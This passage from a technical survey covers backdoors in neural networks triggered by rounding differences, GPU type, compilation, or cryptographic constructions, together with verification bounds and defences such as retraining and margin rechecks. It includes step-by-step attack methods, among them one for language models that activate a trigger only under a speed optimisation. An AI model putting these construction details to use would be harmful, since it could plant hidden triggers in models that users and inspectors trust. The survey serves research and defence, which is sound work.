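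The analyst can then disable the switch by replacing the detector with the fixed number for which the network behaves properly. Software that prepares models for deployment often calculates constant parts in advance to save time. If it did this on a machine that sets off the detector, it would store the malicious value permanently, and the backdoor would be active on every machine that runs the model.

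Nobody appears to have published measurements of such a scan on a collection of real models, so its false-alarm rate is unknown. The rate should be much lower than for a search for silent neurons, because an ordinary trained neuron with hundreds of incoming weights will hardly ever have all of them at exactly zero. Pruned networks are an exception, since pruning sets weights to zero and can disconnect whole neurons. A path check would also list the fixed tables that many models store, such as those that encode a word's position in a text. Most such constants should have the same value on every machine, apart from small rounding errors, so comparing formats and orders would remove them from the list.

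### Adding a pixel to the trigger

Szász and colleagues accept that their backdoors are quite easy to find for anyone who looks, but they suggest that an attacker could make the switch depend on an input pixel as well.

Let p be the brightness, from 0 to 1, of the top-left pixel, which was also the trigger in Zombori and colleagues' first digit classifier. The attacker uses two neurons:

N = ReLU(2^24 + p − 2^24)

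S = ReLU(p − N)

In exact arithmetic, N equals p, so S is always 0. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding p to 2^24 has no effect, so N is always 0 and S equals p. The switch S therefore turns on only if the machine uses 32-bit arithmetic and the pixel is not black. An ordinary accuracy test no longer reveals the backdoor, even on the deployment machine, because no test image has a bright pixel in that corner.

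The path check doesn't flag S because two paths lead to it from the pixel. IBP doesn't flag S either. It gives N the interval [0, 1] in 64-bit arithmetic, then treats p and N as unrelated, so it bounds S only to [0, 1]. This is the same dependency problem as in ReLU(x) − ReLU(x).

Tighter methods can still find the switch. A symbolic method working in exact arithmetic would replace N with p and get p − p = 0, which proves that S is always off. Lossless compression would then delete S, and the backdoor with it. But S would be one of possibly many stably inactive neurons, and its value wouldn't distinguish it from the others. If the method also allowed for rounding, its upper bound would probably be slightly above zero, so it would fail to prove that S is constant.

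If the two copies of 2^24 come from constant neurons, the path check will list them. The attacker can avoid this by making those neurons depend on the pixel too. For example, two identical neurons could each compute ReLU(1 + p), and N could multiply one by 2^24 and the other by −2^24. Their contributions still cancel, and there are no constant neurons left to list. The huge weights remain visible, although Zombori and colleagues showed that an attacker can spread such weights over many layers.

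A constancy scan therefore works well against the published form of these backdoors, but poorly against a version the backdoors' designers have already suggested. To find that version, an analyst has to determine how far rounding can move a neuron's value instead of checking whether the value depends on the input.

### Bounds that hold in any order

A standard result in numerical analysis gives a simple answer for a single sum. Murray uses it in a method for certifying networks as they run in floating point. Suppose a neuron multiplies n inputs by n weights and adds the products. Leaving aside a tiny allowance for numbers very close to zero, the rounding error is at most:

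((1 + u)^n − 1) × (sum of the sizes of the products)

Here u is the largest relative error of one operation, 2^−24 in 32-bit arithmetic and 2^−53 in 64-bit arithmetic. The first factor is close to n × u when n × u is small. The bound holds for every order of addition, so we don't need to try each order.

For the order detector, n is 514 and the sizes of the products add up to about 2^54, so the error in 64-bit arithmetic can be as large as 514 × 2^−53 × 2^54, or about 1,028. The neuron's value is 512 give or take 1,028, and this range includes the 0 that some machines produce. For the precision detector in 32-bit arithmetic, the error is at most about 6, so the range around the exact value of 1 also includes 0. The bound is just as large for the version with a pixel. By comparison, an ordinary neuron with 784 weights of size 0.05 and inputs between 0 and 1 has an error of at most about 0.002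 in 32-bit arithmetic.

These bounds are loose for a single neuron and get looser from layer to layer. Murray keeps track of how far each layer's outputs can be from their exact values. A layer can stretch the error it receives by a limited factor, which depends on its weights, and it adds some rounding error of its own. The image passes if:

(winning margin) − L × ε − (rounding at the image + rounding nearby) > 0

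The winning margin is the gap between the highest score and a competing score. L is a limit on how fast that gap can change in exact arithmetic, and ε is the largest change to the image that the certificate covers. Rounding appears twice because it can affect both the observed score and the scores of nearby images. The certifier must also check that no number becomes too large for the format.

The table shows the percentage of test examples that each network classified correctly and the certifier proved safe. The last column uses an additional 64-bit run of the network to measure some of the errors instead of assuming the worst case.

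| Network | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | Rounding included, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

On most of these networks, accounting for rounding causes only a small drop. The large drop for CIFAR-10 comes more from the task than from the network's size, since another network with the same hidden layers lost less than one percentage point on handwritten characters. Certifying an image took between 2 and 16 milliseconds on a laptop.

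Murray also tested the method on the networks with huge biases whose false certificates had prompted the work. It rejected all 598 certificates that a search had shown to be false, and it certified no images for those networks. It would probably also certify no images for a network containing one of the detectors, because the large weights would make the rounding terms enormous. The user can learn from a refusal that the network is numerically fragile, but not whether somebody made it so on purpose.

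The method certified nothing in 16-bit arithmetic, although many models run in 16 or even 8 bits. The experiments cover only fully connected ReLU networks, and the theory doesn't yet include fused operations or hardware-specific rounding. Murray found that TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, departs from the usual arithmetic rules by replacing extremely small 32-bit results with zero, and offers no supported way to turn this off. An extension of the theory covers that case.

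Earlier verifiers that account for rounding are much more limited. ERAN's GPU version, in 32-bit mode, verified 90.46% of the MNIST images but at most 0.02% of images for each of the four other image networks in Murray's comparison. FMIPVerify, which uses mixed-integer optimisation, has results only for much smaller networks, on images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels.

### Verifying the program instead of the network

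The C code that runs a network specifies the number format and the order of addition, so a verifier can analyse the code without assumptions about either. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* explains that ONNX, a common file format for sharing networks, leaves out much of this detail.

The paper's example is SoftSign, an activation function that computes x / (|x| + 1). In exact arithmetic, its output never falls as x rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, the function returns 0.9375 for x = 15 but about 0.93749994 for x = 15.000003. A proof that assumes the function never decreases would therefore be wrong for the program, though only by a tiny amount.

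Existing software verifiers cannot yet do this task reliably. On networks of up to 170,000 parameters, the eight verifiers in the study, including CBMC and ESBMC, gave the correct verdict 11% of the time on average and a wrong one 3% of the time. They could not reliably check more than a single layer. Giving them explicit code for functions such as tanh made little difference. An annual competition for software verifiers has included these tests since its 2026 edition, which may encourage improvement.

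Even a perfect result would cover only the program that was analysed. If a company verifies C code and then serves the same weights through a GPU library that adds numbers in a different order, the proof doesn't rule out an order detector.

In *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders*, Park, Hwang and colleagues (2026) define an order as a sequence of steps, each of which replaces two numbers with their rounded sum. They prove that, whichever order a system uses, floating-point networks with common activation functions such as ReLU and GELU can exactly represent any function from one set of floating-point numbers to another. This means that for each order, a suitable network exists, but it doesn't help a user determine whether a particular network behaves the same way under two orders.

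JET, the tool by Tsao and Talbot, is theoretically sound but doesn't cover every order in which a deployed machine might add.

*On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks* (Szász, 2026), a set of slides dated 11 February from the group behind the detectors, describes an algorithm that handles changes in the order of addition and two tools based on it, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic. According to the slides, this approach is the only one that can bound the group's own backdoors, and a paper was in preparation. No such paper appears to have been published by early December 2026, so it isn't yet possible to judge how tight the bounds are or how large a network the tools can handle.

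## Backdoors set off by hardware or compilers, with no constant part

The detector neurons of Szász and colleagues are easy to find because they receive no input from the image. But two recent attacks work without a detector, by directly using the small rounding errors that differ from machine to machine. In one, the predicted label changes when the model runs on a different graphics processor (GPU). In the other, a model becomes backdoored when its user compiles it.

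### The same sum on two GPUs

*Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the first attack with a 100 × 100 matrix whose entries are all 0.01. The sum of the squared entries, called the squared Frobenius norm, is exactly 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1. An Nvidia A100 returned about 0.99999994 and an H100 about 0.99999905, which are one step and 16 steps below 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. The results differ because the software chooses a different multiplication routine for each GPU, and the routines group the additions differently.

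A difference of less than one part in a million can change a classifier's label only if the two highest scores are almost equal, so the attack makes them almost equal for an image the attacker has chosen. The attacker supplies the model and knows that the user runs it on two kinds of GPU, perhaps one for development and another for the public service. The chosen image gets the right label on the first and a wrong one on the second. An investigator who reruns the image on a development machine will therefore get the right label.

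### Moving the decision boundary

Suppose a classifier has one input x between 0 and 1 and two scores, x and 1 − x. The scores tie at x = 0.5, which is the decision boundary. To attack the input 0.7, the attacker changes the second score to 1.4 − x. Both scores are now 0.7 at that input, and rounding determines which is higher. In this example, inputs between 0.5 and 0.7 also change label, but a large network has enough weights to move the boundary near one image and leave it almost unchanged elsewhere.

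Möller and colleagues move the boundary through ordinary training on one GPU. The training reduces the gap between the two highest scores for the chosen image and penalises both a wrong label on that GPU and large changes to the weights.

This often leaves the image with the same label on both GPUs, so the attack then alters the rounding errors. Rounding errors don't change smoothly with the weights, so the attack can't use gradients and instead tries 256 variants of the model. Half of them rearrange the weights of consecutive layers so that the GPU adds the same products in a different order, which changes nothing in exact arithmetic. The other half flip five bits in the stored weights. The attack alternates between training and trying variants for up to six rounds, and it discards any variant that keeps less than 95% of the original performance.

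Moving the boundary alone worked in 56% of attempts on the Vision Transformer, an image classifier built like a language model. Adding weight rearrangement raised this to 90%, adding bit flips instead raised it to 94%, and adding both raised it to 96%.

A constancy scan can't detect this kind of backdoor because the attack adds no constant part. In the small example, interval bound propagation gives the two scores ranges of [0, 1] and [0, 1] before the attack, and [0, 1] and [0.4, 1.4] after it. Both scores depend on x before and after the attack. In the real attack, the neurons also still respond to the image, and the attacker adds no switch. Even a scan with perfect bounds would return almost the same list of constant components for the original and backdoored models.

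Looking for a suspicious layer doesn't help much either. Möller and colleagues ran the first layers of a backdoored model on one GPU and the rest on another, moving the split one layer at a time. In the two convolutional networks they tested, no single layer caused the wrong label. Small deviations accumulated over many layers until their total crossed the decision boundary. The attacker also doesn't need to edit a layer that behaves differently on the two GPUs. An attack that could change only the first layer of the Vision Transformer still succeeded 95% of the time.

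### Results on five GPUs

Möller and colleagues used five Nvidia devices: an H100, an A100, an A100 in a mode that divides it into virtual GPUs, an A40 and a Quadro RTX 6000. They tested ResNet-18, EfficientNetV2-S and the Vision Transformer, all trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For each model and each pair of devices, they ran the attack on 100 randomly chosen images.

In 32-bit arithmetic, the reported success rates were above 94% for all pairs except one. The exception was ResNet on the two versions of the A100, which gave bit-for-bit identical results, leaving no difference to exploit. The backdoored models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance. In 16-bit formats, the attack worked almost every time.

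An attacker can also choose a single GPU that will mislabel the image while every other device labels it correctly. The attack succeeded in at least 90% of attempts for most combinations of model and GPU, but in only 64% to 69% for the Vision Transformer on the H100, A40 and RTX 6000.

The attack's main weakness is that it works on only a few chosen images, unlike a sticker, which works on any photograph. Its success rate fell as the number of chosen images rose from one to five. The rate stayed above 50% for up to four images, but the attack was ineffective on larger sets. Each image needs its own adjustment to the boundary, and the adjustments interfere with one another.

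### A model that changes when compiled

A deep learning compiler translates a model into a faster program for a particular machine. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, describe a model that computes ((0.1 × x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0. The compiler combines the constants in advance, so the compiled program computes 0.1 × x + 0.2 instead. The two formulas are equal in exact arithmetic, but their rounding errors differ.

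Chen and colleagues first checked how much compilation changes the outputs of ordinary models. They compiled three image classifiers with three compilers (PyTorch's own, TVM and ONNX Runtime), for both a CPU and a GPU. On 100 test images per model, the scores always changed, but by less than about a millionth, and the labels never changed.

Their attack, DcL-BD, makes such a difference activate a backdoor that works on almost any image. It needs two conditions: the image must contain a small patch, and the user must have compiled the model. The attack has three steps:

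1. It designs a patch that produces larger values in the network's first layer than clean images do.
2. It subtracts a threshold from these values just before the activation function. The threshold lies between the values that the patch usually produces before and after compilation.
3. It retrains the later layers to give the attacker's label when the selected neurons are active and the correct label when they are not.

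For example, suppose the patch produces a value of 5 in the original model and 5.0000005 in the compiled one. With a threshold of 5, a ReLU outputs 0 before compilation and 0.0000005 afterwards, and the later layers learn to react to the difference. Clean images produce values below 5, so the ReLU outputs 0 in both versions.

Chen and colleagues tested six image classifiers with the three compilers on both kinds of hardware. After compilation, the patch produced the attacker's label at least 96.6% of the time, and usually 100%. Before compilation, it did so about as often as random guessing would. The compiled and uncompiled models gave the same label for at least 99.9% of clean images. Four backdoor detectors, run before compilation, gave the backdoored models similar scores to clean models. Accuracy on clean images was up to three percentage points lower than for a classifier without the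 backdoor, but a user who downloads only the backdoored model can't make that comparison.

The attack also had a 99% success rate on text classifiers. It can target one combination of compiler and hardware type. A version aimed at PyTorch's compiler on a GPU succeeded 99.79% of the time in that setting and no more often than chance in the five others.

This backdoor has neurons that hardly ever activate before compilation, even when the patch is present. A search for silent neurons could list them, but they aren't constant. In the example, an image that produced a value of 5.1 would switch the neuron on without any compilation. A correct constancy scan would therefore not list the neuron, unless the attacker's patch happened to produce almost the largest value that any image can.

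### Language models

*Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to seven language models with one to eight billion parameters. The backdoor activates only when the prompt contains a trigger token and the user has turned on an optimisation that makes the model run faster.

The attacker runs the same prompts with and without the optimisation to find the layer where the internal values differ most consistently. The attacker then edits some of that layer's weights to amplify the difference, and retrains the later layers to turn it into the attacker's answer. In the smallest model, this changes 2.44% of one weight matrix. The edited neurons respond to the prompt and use a smooth activation function, so a constancy scan wouldn't list them.

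On tasks with two possible answers, the attacks' average success rate was 85.1% with PyTorch's compiler, 95.4% when the model stored numbers in eight bits, and 61.7% with CUDA Graphs, which mainly changes how the GPU schedules its work. Attacks built for PyTorch's compiler still worked 55.3% of the time when the model ran in vLLM instead.

### How well the defences worked

The table shows how often each backdoor still worked after a defence. The figures for language models are averages with PyTorch's compiler.

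| Defence | GPU backdoor (Möller and colleagues) | Compiler backdoor (Chen and colleagues) | Language models (Wang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise added to the input | little effect up to about 1,000 units in the last place, then a rapid fall | not tested | 47.1% |
| Different batch size | from almost 0% to almost 100% | not tested | not tested as a defence |
| Different precision | 10% to 25% | not tested as a defence | 77.1% |
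| Retraining on clean data | 0% to 6% after one step | 5% to 24% | 0.6% |

A unit in the last place is the gap between neighbouring numbers that the computer can store. For a 32-bit number between 0.5 and 1, a thousand of these units is about 0.00006, far less than one brightness level in an ordinary image. Adding slightly more noise than this should therefore barely reduce the classifier's accuracy, though Möller and colleagues recommend checking this.

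Changing the batch size is an unreliable defense because it replaces one set of rounding errors with another. The backdoor stopped working for some models and GPUs but worked almost as well as before for others.

For the GPU backdoor, changing the precision meant running a 32-bit model partly in 16-bit arithmetic. Wang and colleagues instead raised the precision, which hardly weakened the attack but made the backdoor much easier to notice in a test without the optimisation. In such a test, the share of triggered prompts that still got a normal answer fell from 89.1% to 23.0%.

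Retraining was the most effective defense. A single training step on 256 clean images removed at least 94% of the GPU backdoors, presumably because it moved the decision boundary too far for rounding errors to change the prediction. Retraining was somewhat less effective against the compiler backdoor, whose success rate in three classifiers fell from about 100% to 24.4%, 18.4% and 4.8%, compared with about 10%, 10% and 1% expected by chance.

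Retraining doesn't remove every image on which two machines disagree. Chen and colleagues looked for such images in 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, which they had no reason to suspect had been attacked. They adjusted images until the two highest scores were almost equal, and kept those whose label changed when they compiled the model. They then replaced as many pixels as possible with random values while the label still changed at least 80% of the time. This produced a working trigger for 31 of the 100 models. These natural trojans are much less dangerous than a planted patch, because the triggers cover a large part of the image and the test filled the rest with random pixels instead of real photographs.

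### Comparing the margin with the rounding error

A bound on how far a machine's arithmetic can move the scores would be relevant to these attacks. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) prove in *Same Text, Different Prediction* that the label can't change if no score differs by more than ε between two runs and the gap between the two highest scores is greater than 2ε. The factor of two accounts for the highest score falling by ε while the second rises by ε.

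Suppose ε is 0.00001. An image with scores of 3.2 and 3.1 is safe, because the gap of 0.1 is far above 2ε, or 0.00002. An image chosen for the GPU attack would have scores much closer together, such as 3.200004 and 3.200001, and would not be safe.

*A Framework for Semi-Automatic Precision and Accuracy Analysis* (2020) used this idea before these backdoors existed, to decide how many digits of precision a classifier needs. If the top label always has a probability of at least 0.6, every other label has at most 0.4, so errors of less than 0.1 in each probability can't change the top label.

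To turn the condition into a proof, one needs a value of ε that covers every machine. Murray's certificate supplies one for fully connected networks. If the allowed change to the image is set to zero, the certificate shows that the label is the same for every order of addition. Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Spec2Weights*, use a similar bound that follows the error of each neuron separately:

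new error = |W| × (old error) + γ × (|W| × (|h| + old error) + |b|)

Here h is the previous layer's exact output, and γ is roughly n × u, as in the bound for a single sum. For a small network that reads Roman numerals, the margin was at least 57 times the bound for every numeral from 1 to 3,999, so no order of addition can change its answers.

Most of the other networks in the study have weights that are small whole numbers or short binary fractions. Their sums fit within the available digits, so the computer never rounds them. The order of addition therefore doesn't change the result, and this kind of attack has no rounding differences to exploit. This is guaranteed only for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic or better, not for 16-bit formats, Nvidia's reduced-precision TF32 mode, or fast convolution methods that replace the original products with different ones.

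For large networks, worst-case bounds are usually too loose. If each of 20 layers could triple an incoming error, a bound would have to allow an initial error of 0.00000006 to grow to about 200, more than any realistic gap between scores. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025), which checks whether an outside company has run the agreed model, therefore applies worst-case bounds only to single operations. It also measures the deviations between four types of GPU. For transformers, limits based on these measurements were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the worst-case bounds. Measured limits make the margin test practical for large models, but they don't prove that a larger deviation is impossible.

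Even with perfect bounds, this test could not certify a whole classifier. In exact arithmetic, the scores change continuously as one image gradually turns into another with a different label, so there must be a tie somewhere in between. The test can therefore clear only individual images. An inspector doesn't know which image the attacker chose, so the natural place to run the test is in the live service, which can recompute any close result on a second machine or in higher precision.

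Kasa and colleagues tried this on untampered text classifiers. In 32-bit arithmetic, changing the batch size altered no labels in 226,104 comparisons. In bf16, a 16-bit format, it changed predicted probabilities by up to 56.7 percentage points. Recomputing the 22% of predictions with the smallest margins caught all 44 label changes in a held-out test. Another option is to use routines that give the same result for every batch size, but these made large batches take 1.3 to 1.5 times as long and don't ensure that two different GPUs agree.

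Recomputing close results should work well against the GPU backdoor, which depends on a near tie between the final scores. It may fail against the other two attacks, because they amplify the rounding error inside the network. In the language models, the scores with and without the optimisation stayed almost identical through the early and middle layers, then moved far apart near the edited layer. Each version can therefore give its answer by a wide margin, and a service that rechecks only close results would miss the wrong answer. To catch it, the service would also have to run some confident predictions with and without the optimisation, and even this would work only if one of those inputs contained the trigger.

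## Backdoors whose hidden part cannot feasibly be found

Most of the backdoors described so far escape detection because the analysis is too loose, covers the wrong inputs or handles rounding differently from the deployed machine. A better analysis would catch many of them. But an attacker can use cryptography to hide a backdoor so that even an analyst who has every weight and makes no arithmetic errors may have no feasible way to find an input that activates it. In some networks, the analyst can't even tell whether a backdoor exists.

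### Matching a secret key

Suppose a neuron receives 256 inputs, each 0 or 1, and compares them with a secret key of 256 bits. It computes ReLU(matches − 255), where "matches" is the number of inputs that agree with the key, so it outputs 1 if they all agree and 0 otherwise. An ordinary neuron can do this if each input has a weight of 1 where the key has a 1 and −1 where the key has a 0, and the bias is the number of zeros in the key minus 255.

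A random input activates this neuron with a probability of about 1 in 10^77, so random tests will almost certainly never activate it. Interval bound propagation (IBP) bounds the pre-activation to [−255, 1] and the output to [0, 1]. To find the key, an analyst only has to set each input with a positive weight to 1 and the others to 0, which maximises the pre-activation.

An attacker can make a backdoor's trigger infeasible to find by using a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to invert. The attacker chooses a secret input s, computes F(s) and stores only the result. The network computes F(x) in its early layers, and the last neuron counts how many of the 256 bits of F(x) match F(s). *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) notes that a neural network can compute any Boolean circuit. With ReLUs, for example, ReLU(a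 + b − 1) is an AND gate for bits a and b, and 1 − a inverts a. If pixel values are integers from 0 to 255, ReLU(p − 127) − ReLU(p − 128) turns each pixel p into a bit.

If the inputs of these two gates have the interval [0, 1], so do their outputs, so IBP still returns [0, 1] for the last neuron. Maximising that neuron's pre-activation over the bits it receives now reveals only F(s), and finding an x that produces those bits requires inverting F. A complete verifier would eventually succeed, but it would take infeasibly long. The NP-hardness of checking stability implies only that some networks are hard to analyse, whereas a one-way function lets an attacker deliberately build hard ones while already knowing the answer.

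Even deciding whether the neuron is constant can be infeasible. Suppose F expands 128 bits into 256 bits that no efficient program can distinguish from random ones. Cryptographers can build such a function from any one-way function. If the network's designer stores 256 truly random bits instead of F(s), almost certainly no input produces them, so the neuron is constant. A fast scan that always correctly decided whether the neuron is constant would also distinguish F's outputs from random bits. So if one-way functions exist, which nobody has proved, no constancy scan can be sound, complete and fast for every network.

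### A backdoor that checks signatures

Anyone who sees the secret input s in use can reuse it. Goldwasser and colleagues prevent this with digital signatures. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The company adds a backdoor, then sells applicants advice on which details to change, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves the loan.

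The holder of a secret signing key can compute a signature for any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Without the signing key, it is infeasible to sign a new message, even after seeing many signed ones. The backdoored model treats each input as a message w, a bit y and a signature:

- If the signature is valid for w and y, the model gives the answer that y specifies.
- Otherwise, it gives the original model's answer.

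For a signature of n bits, the attacker changes at most n + 1 inputs. Each application needs its own signature, so the bank can't learn to make new triggers by collecting old ones.

The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. It shows that no efficient program can distinguish the backdoored model from the original by querying it. Even with the weights, no efficient program can find an input on which the two models differ. But Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the circuit that checks signatures, so they acknowledge that someone with the weights may be able to see that the model has a backdoor.

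The neuron that detects a valid signature outputs 0 for every input the analyst can produce. Valid signatures exist, so the neuron isn't constant, and a correct constancy scan would not list it. A search for neurons that output 0 on every tested input would find it, and deleting it would disable the backdoor.

Retraining on clean data usually wouldn't disable the backdoor, because retraining doesn't change silent neurons. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a more general way to protect a backdoor from retraining, by combining three copies of a network by majority vote. Changing any single weight affects at most one copy, so it never changes the vote. Every gradient is therefore zero, and retraining doesn't change the network.

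### Cryptographic circuits in transformers

Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues applied a similar idea to transformers in *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (2024). According to Kaneko's *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), they compiled cryptographic functions directly into the weights. "Unelicitable" means that even a defender who has the weights can't feasibly activate the backdoor. This is weaker than being undetectable, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that a construction compiled into transformer modules like this is not fully undetectable to someone who can see the weights.

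Kaneko proves that an attacker can't get this kind of protection just by adding mislabelled examples to the training data. If training on labelled examples produces a working backdoor, the model has learned the trigger rule from them. A defender with equally many labelled examples can then learn the rule by running the same training.

To test this, Kaneko fine-tuned four language models with seven to nine billion parameters on lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attacker's models followed this rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. Under a hard rule, which used a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both sets of models scored 48% to 51%, no better than guessing.

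The result assumes the defender has correctly labelled triggers, which are usually the hardest to get. But it does show that an attacker needs more control than poisoned labels provide to plant a cryptographic backdoor, such as control over the weights or the random numbers used in training.

### Tampering only with the random numbers

The second construction by Goldwasser and colleagues has no separate circuit to find, and they prove it undetectable even to someone with all the weights and the training data. It applies to a method called random Fourier features, in which the first layer has random weights and training adjusts only the layer after it. Each first-layer neuron computes:

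cos(2π × (g·x + b))

Here g is a list of weights drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and b is a random number between 0 and 1. The attacker chooses a secret vector k and instead draws each g from a slightly different distribution, in which g·k is always very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to the input then shifts every cosine by half a period, which reverses its sign.

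For example, if g·x + b is 0.1, the neuron outputs cos(0.2π), about 0.81. If g·k is 3.5, adding k to x raises g·x + b to 3.6 and changes the output to about −0.81. Every neuron's output changes sign, so their weighted sum does too, and the classifier gives the opposite answer.

None of these neurons is constant or silent, and all of them contribute to the classifier's ordinary answers. To find the backdoor, an analyst would have to notice that the weights don't come from a true Gaussian distribution. The proof that no efficient program can do this assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard even for quantum computers. Much of the cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers relies on the same assumption. However, the key k is the same for every input, so anyone who compares an input with its triggered version learns it.

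Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU neurons. It relies on a different assumption, that no efficient program can detect slightly greater variation along a secret direction involving only a few coordinates. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) uses this assumption to hide backdoors in pre-trained image classifiers, including Vision Transformers. Its proof compares the backdoored model with a copy of the original that has random noise in its weights, not with the original itself.

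### A direction that the network ignores

The cosine backdoor gives its owner less power than it seems to. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report that anyone can efficiently find stronger adversarial inputs for that network without the key. Their own construction gives the trainer an ability that they prove nobody else has, and it works for networks with many layers. The network has to meet three conditions:

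- The first layer has random Gaussian weights and fewer outputs than inputs, and training doesn't change it.
- The later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. This rules out ordinary ReLU but allows leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small number such as 0.01. It also rules out later layers with fewer outputs than inputs.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values.

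The trainer first chooses a secret vector z whose entries are all 1 or −1. For each first-layer neuron, the trainer draws random weights and shifts them slightly so that the neuron's weighted sum for z is almost zero. Suppose z is (1, −1, 1, 1) and the random weights are (0.9, 0.3, −0.4, 1.0). The weighted sum is 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.2. Subtracting 0.3 × z from the weights gives (0.6, 0.6, −0.7, 0.7), which makes the sum 0. With 10,000 inputs, the shift is typically about 0.01 per weight, while the weights have a typical size of 1.

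The first layer's response to x + z is the sum of its responses to x and z, and its response to z is almost zero. The later layers can't magnify this small difference much, so x and x + z produce nearly the same output for every x. A trainer who reveals z can demonstrate this by running the network on 0 and on z and showing that the outputs are close. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that honest developers could use this to prove that they trained a model.

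So z is a hidden direction that has almost no effect on the network's output. Changing any single input still changes the output, but changing the inputs together in the combination given by z barely does. The insensitivity tests described earlier start from input variables the analyst chooses, and here the analyst doesn't know which combination to choose.

A first layer with 10,000 inputs and 100 outputs has at least 9,900 independent input directions that don't affect its output, and linear algebra finds them easily. But their entries usually aren't whole numbers, as pixel values must be, and rounding them spoils the cancellation. For example, a neuron with weights (1, 1.41) is unaffected by the direction (1.41, −1), because 1.41 − 1.41 = 0, but rounding the direction to (1, −1) gives 1 − 1.41 = −0.41. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that finding small whole numbers that cancel anywhere near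 as well as z is infeasible if certain lattice problems are hard.

Honest networks contain such vectors too. There are 2^n ways to choose n entries of 1 or −1, so in a wide enough random layer some choices cancel extremely well by chance. The dishonest trainer's advantage comes from knowing one of these vectors, and the network needn't contain anything unusual.

For n inputs and m first-layer neurons, the theorem gives two guarantees, apart from constants and smaller factors:

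largest advantage of any test for the backdoor ≈ √(m/n)

strength ≥ 2^(n/m) / (√(n × m) × distortion)

The first limit applies even to tests with unlimited computing time. Strength measures how many times closer the trainer's two outputs are than any two an efficient program could find without z. Distortion measures how unevenly the later layers stretch distances. With 10,000 inputs and 100 first-layer neurons, the strength is about 10^27 divided by the distortion. This figure assumes very precise weights. In 32-bit format, rounding alone would raise each neuron's response to z to roughly a millionth, which is still very small.

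Bogdanov and colleagues tried three methods for finding such vectors in a single layer with 100 inputs. The table shows the size of the layer's response; a smaller response means better cancellation.

| First-layer neurons | Response to the secret vector | Best response found without it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 × 10^−10 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 2.6 × 10^−10 | 0.09 |
| 30 | 3.3 × 10^−10 | 0.13 |

The secret vectors in this experiment cancel better than those the theorem covers. A layer of this size without a backdoor would almost certainly contain no vector that cancels as well, so a test with unlimited computing time could detect the tampering. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that no efficient test could, but they haven't proved it.

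"Statistically undetectable" also doesn't mean that detection is impossible at every network size. Shifting the weights reduces the sum of their squares slightly, on average from m × n to m × (n − 1), where m is the number of first-layer neurons and n is the number of inputs. With 10,000 inputs and 100 neurons, using this sum to guess whether the weights were shifted would give the right answer about 51% of the time. For the demonstration network that Bogdanov and colleagues built for pictures of clothing, which has 784 inputs and 256 first-layer neurons, the figure would be about 58%. Other tests might do better, and Bogdanov and colleagues leave an exact calculation for networks of particular sizes to future work.

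The demonstration network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and a simple classifier using those numbers is about 89% accurate. People could not see a change of one brightness level per pixel, so it would hardly matter that the network ignored it. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore added a larger multiple of z. They first made the pictures greyer to keep the pixel values in range, which reduced accuracy to about 86.5%.

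The theorem doesn't cover an ordinary classifier with ten outputs, because some later layer must have fewer outputs than inputs. The trainer could still plant z in such a classifier, and the limit on detection would still apply. But the proof that nobody else can find such pairs would fail, since the later layers discard information and other people might find different images with the same output. The backdoor only makes the network treat two different inputs as almost the same, and doesn't let the trainer choose a label.

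### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The signature backdoor leaves a circuit that an inspector can see but can't trigger. The inspector can remove it without proving what it is for, and this does little harm if accuracy on clean data stays the same. A buyer can also refuse a model if the supplier can't explain a large part of it. To hide such a circuit completely, Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) used a powerful but impractical technique for making programs unreadable. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that this approach requires even honest models to contain unreadable circuits.

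If the attacker tampers only with the random numbers, the user can supply them instead. For their random-feature backdoors, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest either this or having several servers generate the numbers together, which is enough if at least one server is honest. The user would also need proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure, and producing it takes considerably more computation than the training itself. The same precaution should work against the attack that uses the secret vector z, since that attack changes only how the trainer generates the first layer. This doesn't help a user who downloads a finished model.

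*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) studies how to make a finished model safe without first detecting a backdoor. It compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. The methods only query the model, so they don't depend on how well the attacker has hidden the backdoor in the weights.

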